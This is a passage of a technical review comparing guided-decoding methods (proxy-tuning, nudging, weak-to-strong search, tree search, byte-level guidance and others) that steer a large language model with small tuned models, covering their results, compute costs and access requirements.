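With proxy-tuning, too much guidance can cause a different failure, in which answers are fluent but uninformative. Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions. The share of true answers kept rising with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4. They suggest that some chat tuning helps a model address the question, while too much makes it decline to answer. A refusal such as "I cannot comment on that" counts as true because it makes no false claim, and it is fluent, so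 neither perplexity nor a fluency rating would reveal the problem.

Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, reports a much larger loss of fluency, with perplexity measured under the steered model itself. Ahmed steered TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 20 prompts, using tables that count which tokens follow one another in *Don Quixote*, news headlines or scientific abstracts. With the *Don Quixote* tables, perplexity fell from 43 without guidance to 21 at a strength of 0.1, then rose above 1,500 at 0.8 and to around 2,500 at full strength. With the headline tables, it exceeded 25,000. The text steered with the *Don Quixote* tables also became less like the novel, as the share of its word pairs that occur there fell from 48% to 14%.

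Ahmed's formula probably explains the collapse. It adds weighted log-probabilities from the tables to the large model's logits, but only for tokens that appear in the tables, and log-probabilities are never positive. At full strength, a token that follows the last two words 10% of the time in *Don Quixote* has its logit lowered by up to 1.4, while that table leaves the logit of a token that never follows them unchanged. The method thus penalizes many of the tokens it is meant to promote. It also lacks a second guide to cancel what all English text has in common. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about guidance with a matched pair of small models.

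The perplexity figures also need caution. Ahmed used greedy decoding, so every unguided token was the model's most probable token. A perplexity of 43 would mean that these tokens typically had a probability of about one in 43, which is implausibly low for ordinary text. A few extreme cases may dominate the averages, since one continuation with a perplexity of 48,000 would by itself raise the mean over 20 prompts by 2,400. Fine-tuning on headlines cut perplexity by 96.8%, to about 1.4. Ahmed counts this as a gain in fluency, but repetition could explain the drop, since 1.4 is lower than the 2.2 for repetitive text in the Wikipedia comparison.

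*Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on guidance strength. A looped transformer is a language model that passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it chooses a token. The paper's method, LoopCD, measures how the logits change from the first pass to the last and adds a multiple of that change to the last-pass logits. This is a form of contrastive decoding that uses the model's own unfinished prediction in place of a weaker model's.

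In multiple-choice tests, where the model only scores answers it is given, accuracy improved over a wide range of guidance strengths and peaked near 0.5. When the model wrote its own answers, the best range was only 0.2 to 0.3, and higher strengths lowered scores severely. A model with 1.4 billion parameters lost 8 percentage points on the GSM8K word problems at a strength of 0.8 and 20 points at 1.0. On HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions, it lost 10 and 22 points at the same strengths.

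The difference arises because errors accumulate in written answers. Each token becomes part of the text that the model reads next, so one bad choice can spoil everything after it. If guidance ruined one token in 500, about a third of 200-token answers would contain a ruined token, whereas a multiple-choice question involves only one decision. A strength that looks safe in a multiple-choice test may therefore be too high for a chatbot. The particular strengths do not carry over to pairs of tuned and untuned models, because the size of the offsets depends on the models that produce them. In the proxy-tuning experiments, such pairs worked well at a strength of 1.

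Part of LoopCD's adjustment only sharpens the final distribution, as a lower temperature would, without changing the order of the tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the smaller model gained 0.76 points with the full adjustment at a strength of 0.5, and 1.72 points without the sharpening. On a set of science questions, however, sharpening helped the method reach its best results at a lower strength. Sharpening also raises the probability of the tokens a model already ranks highest, so it can lower perplexity without improving any decision.

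Varying the strength from token to token reduces the damage. LoopCD can multiply a maximum strength by one minus the gap between the two highest token probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02, the strength is 7% of the maximum, and if they are 0.40 and 0.35, it is 95%. With this rule, accuracy still improved at maximum strengths from 0.5 to 1.0, where a fixed strength overshot. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, the rule raised the score of a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model from 61.9% to 73.3%, compared with 70.6% for a fixed strength.

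The rule suits a method meant to settle close decisions. It would suit a tuned pair less well, because tuning often has to override a choice to which the large model assigns high probability. For example, an untuned model may assign a probability near 1 to following a question with another question, and the rule would then almost switch off guidance at the token where the answer should begin.

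## Which tokens are changed, and what guidance costs

Guided decoding computes an offset for every token in the vocabulary at every step, but at most steps the large model's first choice stays the same. In their chat-tuning experiments with proxy-tuning, Liu and colleagues found that guidance replaced the large model's most probable token at 13.5% of positions on the GSM word problems, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm's open-ended requests, 18.0% on TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen. On all four, changes were most frequent near the start of an answer.

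A few changes can still produce a completely different answer, because every later token depends on them. When asked in a word problem how much Janet earns from selling her ducks' eggs, the untuned 13B model gave only a wrong figure, $16, while the guided model worked through the problem and reached the correct $18. But guiding only the first few tokens has limited effect, because the untuned model tends to repeat itself endlessly once guidance stops.

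### Style, reasoning and knowledge

Liu and colleagues measured how much guidance raised the probability of the guided 13B model's top token at each step. In equations from the word problems, the average increase was 0.131 on the left side and 0.056 on the right. Writing "16 − 3" on the left requires deciding how to solve the problem, whereas the "13" on the right follows from that expression.

On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues listed the ten words whose probability rose most, including "There" (as in "There is no scientific"), "common" ("is a common myth"), "provide" ("I cannot provide"), "several" ("depending on several factors") and "Additionally". They consider both results consistent with the view that chat tuning mainly affects reasoning and style and adds little knowledge.

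The measurements are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Once the left side of an equation is complete, the right side has a single correct value, and the large model probably gives it a high probability already. A token at 0.94 can gain at most 0.06, so the increase on the right may be smaller only because there is less room for one. Arithmetic such as 16 − 3 is also a poor test of stored facts. The word list includes only words that occurred at least 100 times in the answers to 817 questions. Names and dates rarely recur that often, so stock phrases would dominate the list even if guidance had also promoted many facts.

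Style and content are also hard to separate. An answer that begins "There is no scientific" will probably deny the claim in the question. Guidance raised the 13B model's share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 56.9% to 90.5%, perhaps largely through openings like this one.

Mitchell and colleagues compared the guided distribution with the small tuned model's instead of the large model's, which shows where larger pretraining makes a difference. In their example answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the total variation distance between the two was small for most tokens and very large for a few, including one in the calorie figure. This fits the idea that the small pair provides the manner of an answer and the large model provides the facts, but it is only one answer. Their earlier finding that factual accuracy improved mostly with the scale of pretraining is stronger evidence.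 None of this applies to tuning on code or recent news, which is meant to teach new material.

### Nudging: borrowing words when the large model is uncertain

If guidance matters at only a few positions, a program could save computation by guiding only those. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) looked for a signal that would identify them. They generated answers with large tuned models and marked every position where the tuned model's top token was not among the untuned model's top three. For Llama 2 70B on word problems, the untuned model's top probability was below 0.5 at only 11% of all positions, but these included over 80% of the marked positions.

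They also checked whether a small tuned model could replace the large one at the marked positions. For Llama 2, the large tuned model's top token was among the small model's top three in 65% to 83% of cases, depending on the task. For OLMo, an open model family, the figure was only 38% to 47%.

Their method, nudging, uses one small tuned model and no offset:

1. The large untuned model writes until its top token's probability falls below a threshold, which was 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other families.
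2. The small tuned model reads the text so far and writes a short continuation.
3. If that continuation reaches the end of the answer, the program adds all of it and stops.
4. Otherwise, the program keeps only the first word, and the large model continues from there.

About 10% of the output comes from the small model. The table gives average scores over 11 tests of mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge.

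| Large and small model | Large untuned | Small tuned, alone | Nudged | Large directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Two tests have a large effect on these averages. In one, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, and the tuned Llama and Gemma models often answer that the chance is 50%. In the other, the model must give the last letters of several words. Without these two tests, the nudged Llama model averages 60.0 and the directly tuned one 61.6, while the nudged Gemma model averages 71.6 and the directly tuned one 80.6.

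Nudging also beat proxy-tuning on samples of 200 questions per test, by 4.8 points for Llama, 9.7 for Gemma and 5.7 for OLMo. However, Fei and colleagues chose the nudging thresholds that gave the best results, while proxy-tuning had no such setting to adjust.

The method depends on the large model being uncertain where its output needs to change. Like LoopCD's rule for varying the strength, it does little where the large model is confidently wrong. When the method uses the small model's word, that word completely replaces the large model's choice, whereas adding an offset would keep the large model's scores in the sum.

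### Sparse junction steering

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, apply the same idea to a value model. They train it so that its scores for partial versions of an answer average to the rating that a separate reward model gives the complete answer. During decoding, if the entropy of the large model's next-token distribution is above a threshold, the value model scores the ten most likely tokens, and the program multiplies each one's probability by *e* to the power of its score. Otherwise, the distribution stays unchanged.

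They compared the entropy trigger with several others, such as random positions, the first tokens of an answer, and points where the model's attention reaches far back in the text. Entropy worked best overall. When the program steered few tokens, steering only the first ones did about as well on harmful requests, because the high-entropy positions in those answers cluster near the start. It did worse on ordinary requests, where high-entropy positions are spread more evenly. The best entropy threshold was usually around 1.0, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among three tokens.

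Results were usually best when the program steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, a much larger share than nudging changes. On ordinary requests, GPT-4o rated the untuned Qwen3-4B's answers at 7.17 out of 10. Steering every token raised this only to 7.18, but steering selected tokens raised it to 7.69, slightly above the directly tuned model's 7.62. On harmful requests, steering every token scored slightly higher than steering selected ones, 9.56 to 9.34. The gains also depended on the large model. Llama-3.2-3B reached only 6.25 on ordinary requests, compared with 7.37 for its tuned version.

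In these comparisons, the value model was as large as the model it steered. Hu and colleagues also used a 4B value model to steer 8B and 14B models, and the share of tokens that was best to steer was often even lower. These experiments did not use the offset from a small pair, so they are only indirect evidence that guided decoding would benefit from skipping tokens.

Skipping tokens would also save less computation with a small pair than with the value model. The value model evaluates ten candidates separately at each steered token, so limiting it to 20% of tokens cuts the average from ten evaluations per token to two. A small pair needs only one pass through each model to score the whole vocabulary. When steering resumes after a gap, both small models must also process the skipped tokens, although they can do this in a single pass.

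### Varying the strength

Two other methods guide every token but vary the strength. Dynamic logits fusion, by Fan and colleagues, sets the strength at each step so that guidance moves the large model's distribution about as far as tuning moved the small model's. On word problems, the strength moved repeatedly between its lower and upper limits.

With Llama 2 13B guided by a 7B pair, the method averaged 46.1 over five tests, compared with 44.4 for a fixed strength of 1 and 44.1 for the small tuned model alone. The untuned large model scored 29.9, and tuning it directly raised that to 47.8. The method closed 90% of the gap between those two scores, and the fixed strength closed 81%. Fan and colleagues say the method closed 96.4% of the gap, but that figure is the guided score divided by the directly tuned score.

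With a 1.1B pair, adjusting the strength closed 28% of the gap, compared with 10% at a fixed strength. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, the large model still scored lower with this pair than without guidance, so adjusting the strength doesn't make up for a pair that steers the model toward worse answers. The method can also choose among several small tuned models at each step. With four of them, each tuned for a different task, the 13B model's overall score rose only from 37.9 to 39.4. A 13B model tuned on all four tasks together scored 45.7.

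Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, set the guidance strength once for each input instead of once for each token. For image captioning, a small vision network uses the picture to predict how much weight to give the large model, the small tuned model and the small untuned model, which takes 0.03 seconds. They tested the method on medical images, including X-rays, and on everyday photographs, and report that it matched fully tuned models and that its captions mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the picture. However, the two small models can receive different weights, so the errors they share may no longer cancel.

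### The cost of running three models

Without any of these shortcuts, every new token requires one pass through the large model and one through each small model. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so two 7B models add about 20% to the computation of a 70B model and more than double that of a 13B model.

Guided decoding was slower than using a directly tuned model when Liu and colleagues ran its three models one after another on the same hardware. A 512-token answer took 88 seconds with guided Llama 2 70B and 56 seconds with the directly tuned 70B model. At 13B, the times were 42 and 16 seconds. In a pilot test, they ran the three models at the same time on separate processors. Guided decoding was then about as fast as a directly tuned model, but it needed three processors instead of one.

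All three models must also fit in memory. At two bytes per weight, Llama 2 70B takes up 140 gigabytes and the two small models take up another 28. Each model needs its own cache of intermediate results for the text so far, to avoid recomputing them at every step. The models can't share a cache because their internal values differ. The caches take up more memory as the texts get longer and as more texts are generated at once.

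Caching also affects speed comparisons. Fei and colleagues report that proxy-tuning took 18.6 times as long as nudging on 100 word problems, but they ran both methods without keeping caches between calls. This severely disadvantages proxy-tuning, which calls all three models for every token. With caching, nudging is still faster, but by much less. It takes about 15% longer than the large model alone, while Liu and colleagues measured an increase of 42% to 63% for proxy-tuning at 70B.

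### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, the drafting technique introduced earlier, can speed up guided decoding without changing its output. Mitchell and colleagues adapted it as follows:

1. The small tuned model drafts a block of several tokens, and the program saves its scores for each position.
2. The large model and the small untuned model each read the whole block in a single pass.
3. The program now has all three sets of scores, so it calculates the guided distribution at every position in the block.
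4. It draws a token from each guided distribution in turn, using the same random seed that the small tuned model used at that position. As long as the two tokens match, it keeps the draft.
5. At the first mismatch, it uses the token from the guided distribution, discards the rest of the block and starts a new draft.

Using the same seed makes the two draws match more often when the distributions are similar. The method is fast only if the small tuned model usually picks the token that guidance would pick, as the cauliflower example suggests.

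The table gives the speed, in tokens per second, of Llama 2 70B guided by a pair of 7B models on the everyday conversation prompts and Reddit questions from the earlier experiments.

| Tokens drafted at a time | Conversation prompts | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

Very long blocks waste work because the program discards everything after the first mismatch. If each drafted token has an 85% chance of matching, a block of 8 gives 4.9 usable tokens on average and a block of 16 gives 6.2, so twice as much drafting produces only about a quarter more text.

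With blocks of 8, guided decoding was faster than the directly tuned 70B model running normally, which produced 9.3 tokens per second on the Reddit questions. This doesn't mean guidance takes less compute, because the tuned 70B model could also use the small tuned model to draft its text, and it wouldn't need the small untuned model.

### When tuning the large model is cheaper

Tuning the large model takes more computation at the start but avoids the extra computation of guiding every answer. Liu and colleagues compared tuning all the weights of a 7B model with tuning a 70B model using LoRA, a less demanding method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. On four A100 processors, tuning the 70B model with LoRA took 39 hours for the word problems and 459 hours for the trivia questions. Tuning the 7B model took 2.6 and 30 hours.

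These times and the measured delays allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. For the word problems, tuning only the small model saves 147 processor-hours. Guidance then adds 32 seconds on five processors to each 512-token answer, which uses up the saving after about 3,300 answers. For trivia, assuming eight tokens per answer, the saving from tuning only the small model lasts for about 2.3 million answers. Both estimates assume that the system writes one answer at a time. Real services process many texts together, which reduces the extra processor time per answer and raises the break-even point.

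Fan and colleagues timed large batches on an H100 processor. Tuning a 7B model instead of a 13B model saved 588 seconds per 1,000 training examples, but proxy-tuning added 98 seconds per 1,000 answers. The time saved is therefore used up after six answers per training example, or about 45,000 answers for the 7,500 word problems. With LoRA, this falls to about 19,000 answers, because tuning the 13B model takes less time.

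The 70B model tuned with LoRA also gave better answers than the guided one, scoring 63.0% compared with 53.9% on word problems and 75.3% compared with 62.7% on trivia. At 13B, LoRA was better on trivia but worse on word problems. Tuning is usually the better choice for anyone who can tune the large model and expects to use it heavily.

Guidance is more attractive when tuning the large model is very expensive and a small tuned version already exists. Fei and colleagues note that one stage of tuning Tulu 3 405B, an open chat model, took 11,776 H100 hours. Guidance also suits a developer who wants to test a new kind of tuning before applying it to the large model.

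## Guiding a model with a different vocabulary or hidden scores

The guidance formula adds the models' scores entry by entry, so a given position must stand for the same token in every model's list of scores. Models from different families usually don't meet this condition because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. One tokenizer may treat " world" (with its leading space) as a single token, while another splits it into " wor" and "ld".

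Matching tokens by their spelling doesn't solve the problem, because a token's probability depends on how the rest of the text is split. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OLMo2-1B. After "Hello", the model gives the token " world" a probability of 0.03. If the text instead ends in "Hello wor", it gives "ld" only 0.0005, although the extra letters should make "world" more likely. The model's training data never split "world" this way, because the tokenizer always produces the single token.

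Guidance also requires the large model's score for every token. If an interface returns only the few most likely tokens, the program can rerank those but can't promote any others. A token that the large model almost never produces, like the four hash symbols in the word-problem answers, would rarely be on that list. The interface must also accept a partial answer, because the program picks each token itself and then has the large model continue from there.

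### Guiding one byte at a time

Hayase and colleagues remove the vocabulary mismatch by converting every model's predictions from tokens to bytes. A byte is a unit of stored text with 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character typically takes three. Once all three models predict the next byte, their scores cover the same set of values.

Suppose a model is given the text "I like" and assigns " cats" a probability of 0.12, " cars" 0.06 and " cakes" 0.02, and no other token begins with " ca". To predict the letter after "I like ca", the program divides each of these probabilities by their sum, 0.20. The next letter is "t" with probability 0.6, "r" with 0.3 and "k" with 0.1. A model that splits these words into different tokens can also supply probabilities for these three letters.

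In general, the program must consider every sequence of tokens that spells the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. Scoring all of them for a 100-character passage would mean running the model on about 2 × 10^30 tokens. Hayase and colleagues keep only the sequences that the tokenizer could actually produce, which differ only near the end of the text. This adds an average of 0.72 tokens to the 23.5 that the passage needs anyway. The conversion hardly affects prediction quality. OLMo2-1B needs 0.87 bits per character of English text when it predicts characters, compared with 0.85 when it predicts tokens.

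They then used OLMo2-1B and its instruction-tuned version to guide the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different tokenizer.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo2-1B tuned, alone | Llama 3.1 8B, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

AlpacaEval 2 gives a win rate against a reference model's answers, adjusted for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. On this test the guided model tied with the small tuned model, although Hayase and colleagues say that it consistently did better. The larger model apparently added nothing to open-ended answers. On MMLU, the untuned model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so much of its gain may come from learning to answer in the required form. The strongest result is on the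 word problems, where guidance added 21 points even though the untuned model had five worked examples to follow and already solved more than half the problems. There was no directly tuned Llama for comparison, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap guidance closed.

The main drawback is speed. English text averages about 4.5 characters per token, so the program takes four or five steps where ordinary guidance takes one. It also renormalises after every byte, so it chooses the first letter of a word before comparing whole words. This is a smaller-scale version of the problem that makes token-by-token guidance miss the target distribution. The method works with byte-pair encoding, the most common type of tokenizer, but not with some older types. It still needs all of each model's token scores.

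### Guiding GPT-3.5 with five scores

In the proxy-tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues tried to guide a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they could reach only through a paid interface. The interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also couldn't continue a partial answer, since every request started a new turn in the conversation, so guidance could affect only a single token.

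Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token: A, B, C or D. Both models have tokens for these letters, so the rest of the vocabulary doesn't matter. The questions came from RealtimeQA, a collection based on news sites, and covered June 2022 to December 2023, after the September 2021 cutoff that OpenAI gave for GPT-3.5's training data. For the small tuned model, they trained Llama 2 7B further on news articles. They then added the offsets to GPT-3.5's log-probabilities for the four letters and chose the letter with the highest total.

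GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers out of nearly 3,500. The small model scored 28.4% before the extra training and 37.2% after it, so a pair much weaker than GPT-3.5 still improved GPT-3.5's answers. However, Liu and colleagues found the training articles by searching for the test questions. They did this to save computation, and acknowledge that a realistic version would train on recent web pages in general. A small model trained that way would probably know less about these questions.

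The restrictions applied to one version of one model, and other interfaces may be more or less open. *KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) still described the output probabilities of large models as often inaccessible or unstable. Liu and colleagues encouraged companies to share these probabilities so that customers could adapt private models, though the same access would also help people who want to remove a model's safeguards.

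### Weak-to-strong search

Weak-to-strong search needs no scores from the large model. Zhou and colleagues have the large model generate several possible continuations and use the pair of small models to choose which to keep. The small models receive the continuations as text and split them with their own tokenizer, so the large model can have a different vocabulary.

This procedure, called chunk-level beam search, has three settings: the number of partial texts to keep (W), the number of continuations to sample from each (K), and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

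1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. Have the large model write K continuations of L tokens for each partial text, which gives W × K candidates.
3. Score each candidate by the small tuned model's log-probability for the whole answer so far, minus the small untuned model's.
4. Keep the W candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every remaining text is finished, then return the one with the highest score.

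Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a film review, a pair tuned towards positive reviews, and W and K both set to 2. The two partial texts are "My wife and I really" and "My wife and I indeed". The large model continues the first with "like the fun story", which scores 5.1, and "hate the boring plot", which scores 0.8. It continues the second with "liked the nice play", which scores 4.7, and "found it too long", which scores 0.4. The program keeps the two highest-scoring texts, both positive, and samples two continuations from each. If "hate the boring plot" had scored 4.9, both surviving texts would have begun "My wife and I really", and the program would have permanently dropped the opening with "indeed".

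The search scores a partial text by the log-ratio, which is a value function for the small model but not exactly one for the large model, so it can discard a text that would have turned out well. Discarding texts early still makes the search efficient. With W set to 1, K to N and no limit on the length of a continuation, the method becomes best-of-N, which chooses only among complete answers. If an answer has ten chunks and the large model has a 50% chance of writing each one well, only one complete answer in 1,024 will be good throughout, on average, and best-of-16 will find one about 1.6% of the time. A search with W = 1 and K = 16 generates the same amount of text, but it has 16 chances to find a good chunk in every round and nearly always succeeds. This assumes that the small pair's scores distinguish good chunks from bad ones.

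### Sentiment and summarisation tests

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on positive film reviews and on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on preferences generated by a separate reward model, then used that reward model to score the guided text. For reviews, the reward is the logarithm of the odds a classifier gives that the text is positive, so a reward of 4.6 means odds of about 100 to 1.

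The table gives the average reward for two of the large models with different values of W and K, always in chunks of five tokens. When K is 1, the program discards nothing before the end, so W = 16 and K = 1 is the same as best-of-16.

| W, K | GPT-2 XL, reviews | Llama 2 7B, reviews | GPT-2 XL, summaries | Llama 2 7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (no guidance) | 1.77 | 1.86 | −0.87 | 0.65 |
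| 16, 1 (best-of-16) | 3.57 | 3.12 | −0.22 | 1.08 |
| 8, 2 | 4.36 | 3.75 | 1.01 | 1.65 |
| 4, 4 | 4.52 | 4.05 | 0.63 | 1.61 |
| 2, 8 | 4.62 | 4.12 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| 1, 16 | 4.61 | 4.09 | −0.20 | 1.35 |

All the settings below the first row produce 16 candidates at a time, so they take about the same amount of computation. For reviews, keeping only one or two partial texts worked best. For summaries, keeping eight was better, and keeping only one gave GPT-2 XL almost no advantage over best-of-16. A review can sound positive from its first words, but the quality of a summary is harder to judge halfway through, so it helps to keep more partial texts.

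Zhou and colleagues also compared the search with emulated fine-tuning, the usual method of adding the offset to the scores. They could do this only for the two GPT-2 models, because the Llama models have a different vocabulary. On reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better with a guidance strength of 4, the best of the five they tried. On summaries, the search did clearly better. They suggest that changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", is enough to change sentiment, while a good summary requires changes to longer passages.

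The small tuned model had a reward of about 4.6 on reviews by itself, so most of the guided models were no better than their guide. The summarisation results are more convincing evidence for weak-to-strong guidance, because three of the four large models already summarised better than the small tuned model and its guidance still improved them, nearly to the level of direct tuning.

### Instruction-following in 2024

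For a harder test, Zhou and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the competing answers and judged the comparisons. The guides were existing 7B models. Preference tuning had raised Zephyr's length-adjusted win rate from 7.5% to 13.2%. The large models had all already been instruction-tuned, so the aim was to improve them further. The table gives their win rates in percent when guided by the Zephyr pair.

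| Large model | Without guidance | Best-of-N | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 |

The search sampled 16 candidates at a time for the 7B and 8B models and four for the others, and N always equaled the number of candidates. Emulated fine-tuning was possible only with Llama 2, and it slightly lowered both models' win rates even at its best strength.

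A second pair, from the Tulu family, gave similar results, even though its tuned and untuned versions scored only 9.5% and 9.0%. With this pair, Llama 3 70B reached 39.1%. Like the small reasoning pair described earlier, this pair shows that a guide can be useful without writing good answers itself. Zhou and colleagues also ran a beam search without a guide, ranking texts by the large model's own probabilities, and found no consistent improvement.

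Much of the gain in the table comes from generating several answers and choosing among them. Best-of-4 accounted for 62% of the improvement for Llama 3 70B and 88% for GPT-3.5. The remaining 0.5 points for GPT-3.5 correspond to about four prompts, too few to be clear evidence. The search had less opportunity to help with GPT-3.5 because Zhou and colleagues used chunks of 100 tokens, compared with 30 for the other models. The interface kept nothing in memory between requests, so each new chunk required sending and processing the whole text again.

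Unlike the version in the proxy-tuning experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct could also continue a partial answer, which the search requires. When an interface offers only complete answers, only the best-of-N form of the method works, but judging by these results, it would still provide a good part of the benefit.

### Tree search

Beam search can never return to a text it has discarded. In *W2S-AlignTree* (2025), Ding, Wang and colleagues replace it with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. The partial texts form a tree, and each branch adds a chunk. The program repeats four steps:

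1. **Selection.** Starting from the prompt, follow the most promising branches to a partial text with no continuations yet.
2. **Expansion.** Choose several of the large model's most likely next tokens at random, and have the large model extend each into a chunk.
3. **Evaluation.** Score each new text with the small pair's log-ratio, as in weak-to-strong search.
4. **Backpropagation.** Pass the highest score back up the tree, so that each partial text carries the score of the best continuation found so far.

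After its allotted rounds, the program collects the finished texts from the most promising branches and ranks them by their complete scores.

To decide which branch is most promising, the program adds a bonus to the score of each:

score + c × P × √(visits to the parent) ÷ (1 + visits to this branch) × (1 + w × H)

P is the typical probability per token that the large model gives the chunk, H is the entropy of the large model's prediction, and c and w are settings. Suppose two branches from the same text score 5.1 and 4.7. The program has visited the first branch three times, the second branch never, and their parent four times. With c = 2, P = 0.5 for both branches and w = 0, the totals are 5.6 and 6.7, so the program tries the second branch next. Beam search with W = 1 would already have discarded that branch. The entropy term makes the program explore more widely where the large model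 is uncertain.

Ding and colleagues compared tree search with chunk-level beam search and best-of-N. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote positive reviews, tree search got an average reward of 4.79, compared with 4.36 for beam search. They also used a pair of 1B Llama models to guide eight models on general instructions, and scored the answers with two reward models. Tree search had the highest score in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Beam search had the highest in the other four, all with Llama 3 8B Instruct or Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

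In the same experiment, guided search raised the untuned Llama 3 8B's score on one reward model from −0.68 to −0.10, but the small tuned model scored 0.64 by itself. The order was the same on the other reward model. A search can only choose among texts that the large model writes, and an untuned model may seldom write a good one. Adding the offset to every token doesn't have this problem.

Passing back the best score mattered more than the entropy term. When Ding and colleagues passed back the average score instead, Llama 3 8B's reward fell from 4.80 to 3.29 on reviews and from 2.18 to 1.46 on summaries. Removing the entropy term lowered it only to 4.57 and 2.12. Without that term, the program no longer needs the large model's full next-token distribution. It still needs token probabilities, so it requires more access to the model than weak-to-strong search does.

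Both searches rely on the small pair to rank texts as a tuned large model would. *W2S-AlignTree* includes a proof that the small pair does this under two assumptions. The small tuned model's probabilities must be proportional to the large tuned model's probabilities raised to some positive power, and the two untuned models must be related in the same way, with the same power. The small pair's log-ratio is then a fixed positive multiple of the large pair's, plus a constant, so both pairs rank all texts in the same order.

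These assumptions are much stronger than the proof needs. They imply that the untuned small model ranks every possible text in the same order as the large one, with probabilities that are only flatter or sharper. They fail if, for example, the small model gives the wrong city a higher probability than the right one and the large model does not. The candidates are still ranked correctly if tuning changes both models in similar ways, as guided decoding generally assumes. Ding and colleagues allow for some error and note that the ranking holds if the error is small or similar across the candidates.

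### Passing text to a small model

KnowProxy replaces the log-ratio with text from the large model. Lee and colleagues prompt the large model to write several statements relevant to a question, then train a small model to answer correctly from those statements. For example, if the question asks where to find a wealth of information, the large model might write that libraries provide access to books, and the small model learns to pick "library" from the options.

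When the system is in use, the large model writes the statements and an answer. Each statement comes with a confidence value. In one example, the values are 0.85, 0.95 and 0.87, and the overall confidence is their product, 0.70. If the overall confidence is high, the system accepts the large model's answer. If it is low, the small model reads the statements and answers instead, so the small model runs only when it might help.

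Lee and colleagues report that the method matched or outperformed probability-based methods across a range of reasoning tests. They also trained a small model on statements from a Llama model, then used it with statements from ChatGPT without retraining it. An offset pair can also move from one large model to another, but only if the program can line up their scores.

KnowProxy is only loosely related to guided decoding, because the small model replaces the large model's answer instead of changing how the large model writes it. The method suits questions that have a short, definite answer and a set of correct examples to train on. It would be a poor way to improve a long essay, since the small model would have to write the essay itself.

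### Access, cost and drift

The methods also differ in how far they can move the output from the large model's distribution. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the large model, because it has only N chances to draw it. Its KL divergence from the large model is therefore at most log N, or 2.8 nats for N = 16. In weak-to-strong search, each round can multiply the probability of a text by at most K, and the W starting copies can add a factor of at most W. After T rounds, the divergence is therefore at most log W + T × log K.

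For a 300-token answer in chunks of 30, this ceiling is 7.6 nats when W and K are both 2, and 15.2 when they are both 4. If the chunks are 100 tokens long and W and K are both 2, it is 2.8. Shorter chunks and more candidates give the small pair more control, but Zhou and colleagues warn that they can also lead to over-optimisation, where the text scores well with the guide but is no better.

| Method | What the large model must provide | Main extra cost | Limit on drift |
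|---|---|---|---|
| Adding offsets | All token scores, same vocabulary, continuation of partial answers | Two small models at every token | None in general |
| Byte-level guidance | All token scores, continuation of partial answers | Four or five steps per English token | None in general |
| Guidance with five scores | Log-probabilities for the answer letters | One pass through each small model | Only the listed answers can change places |
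| Tree search | Token probabilities, continuation of partial answers | Many sampled chunks, some never used | Every chunk starts with a likely token |
| Weak-to-strong search | Sampled text, continuation of partial answers | W × K times as much generated text | log W + T × log K |
| Best-of-N | Complete sampled answers | N times as much generated text | log N |
| KnowProxy | Written statements and an answer | Training a small model for each task | The large model's text stays the same |

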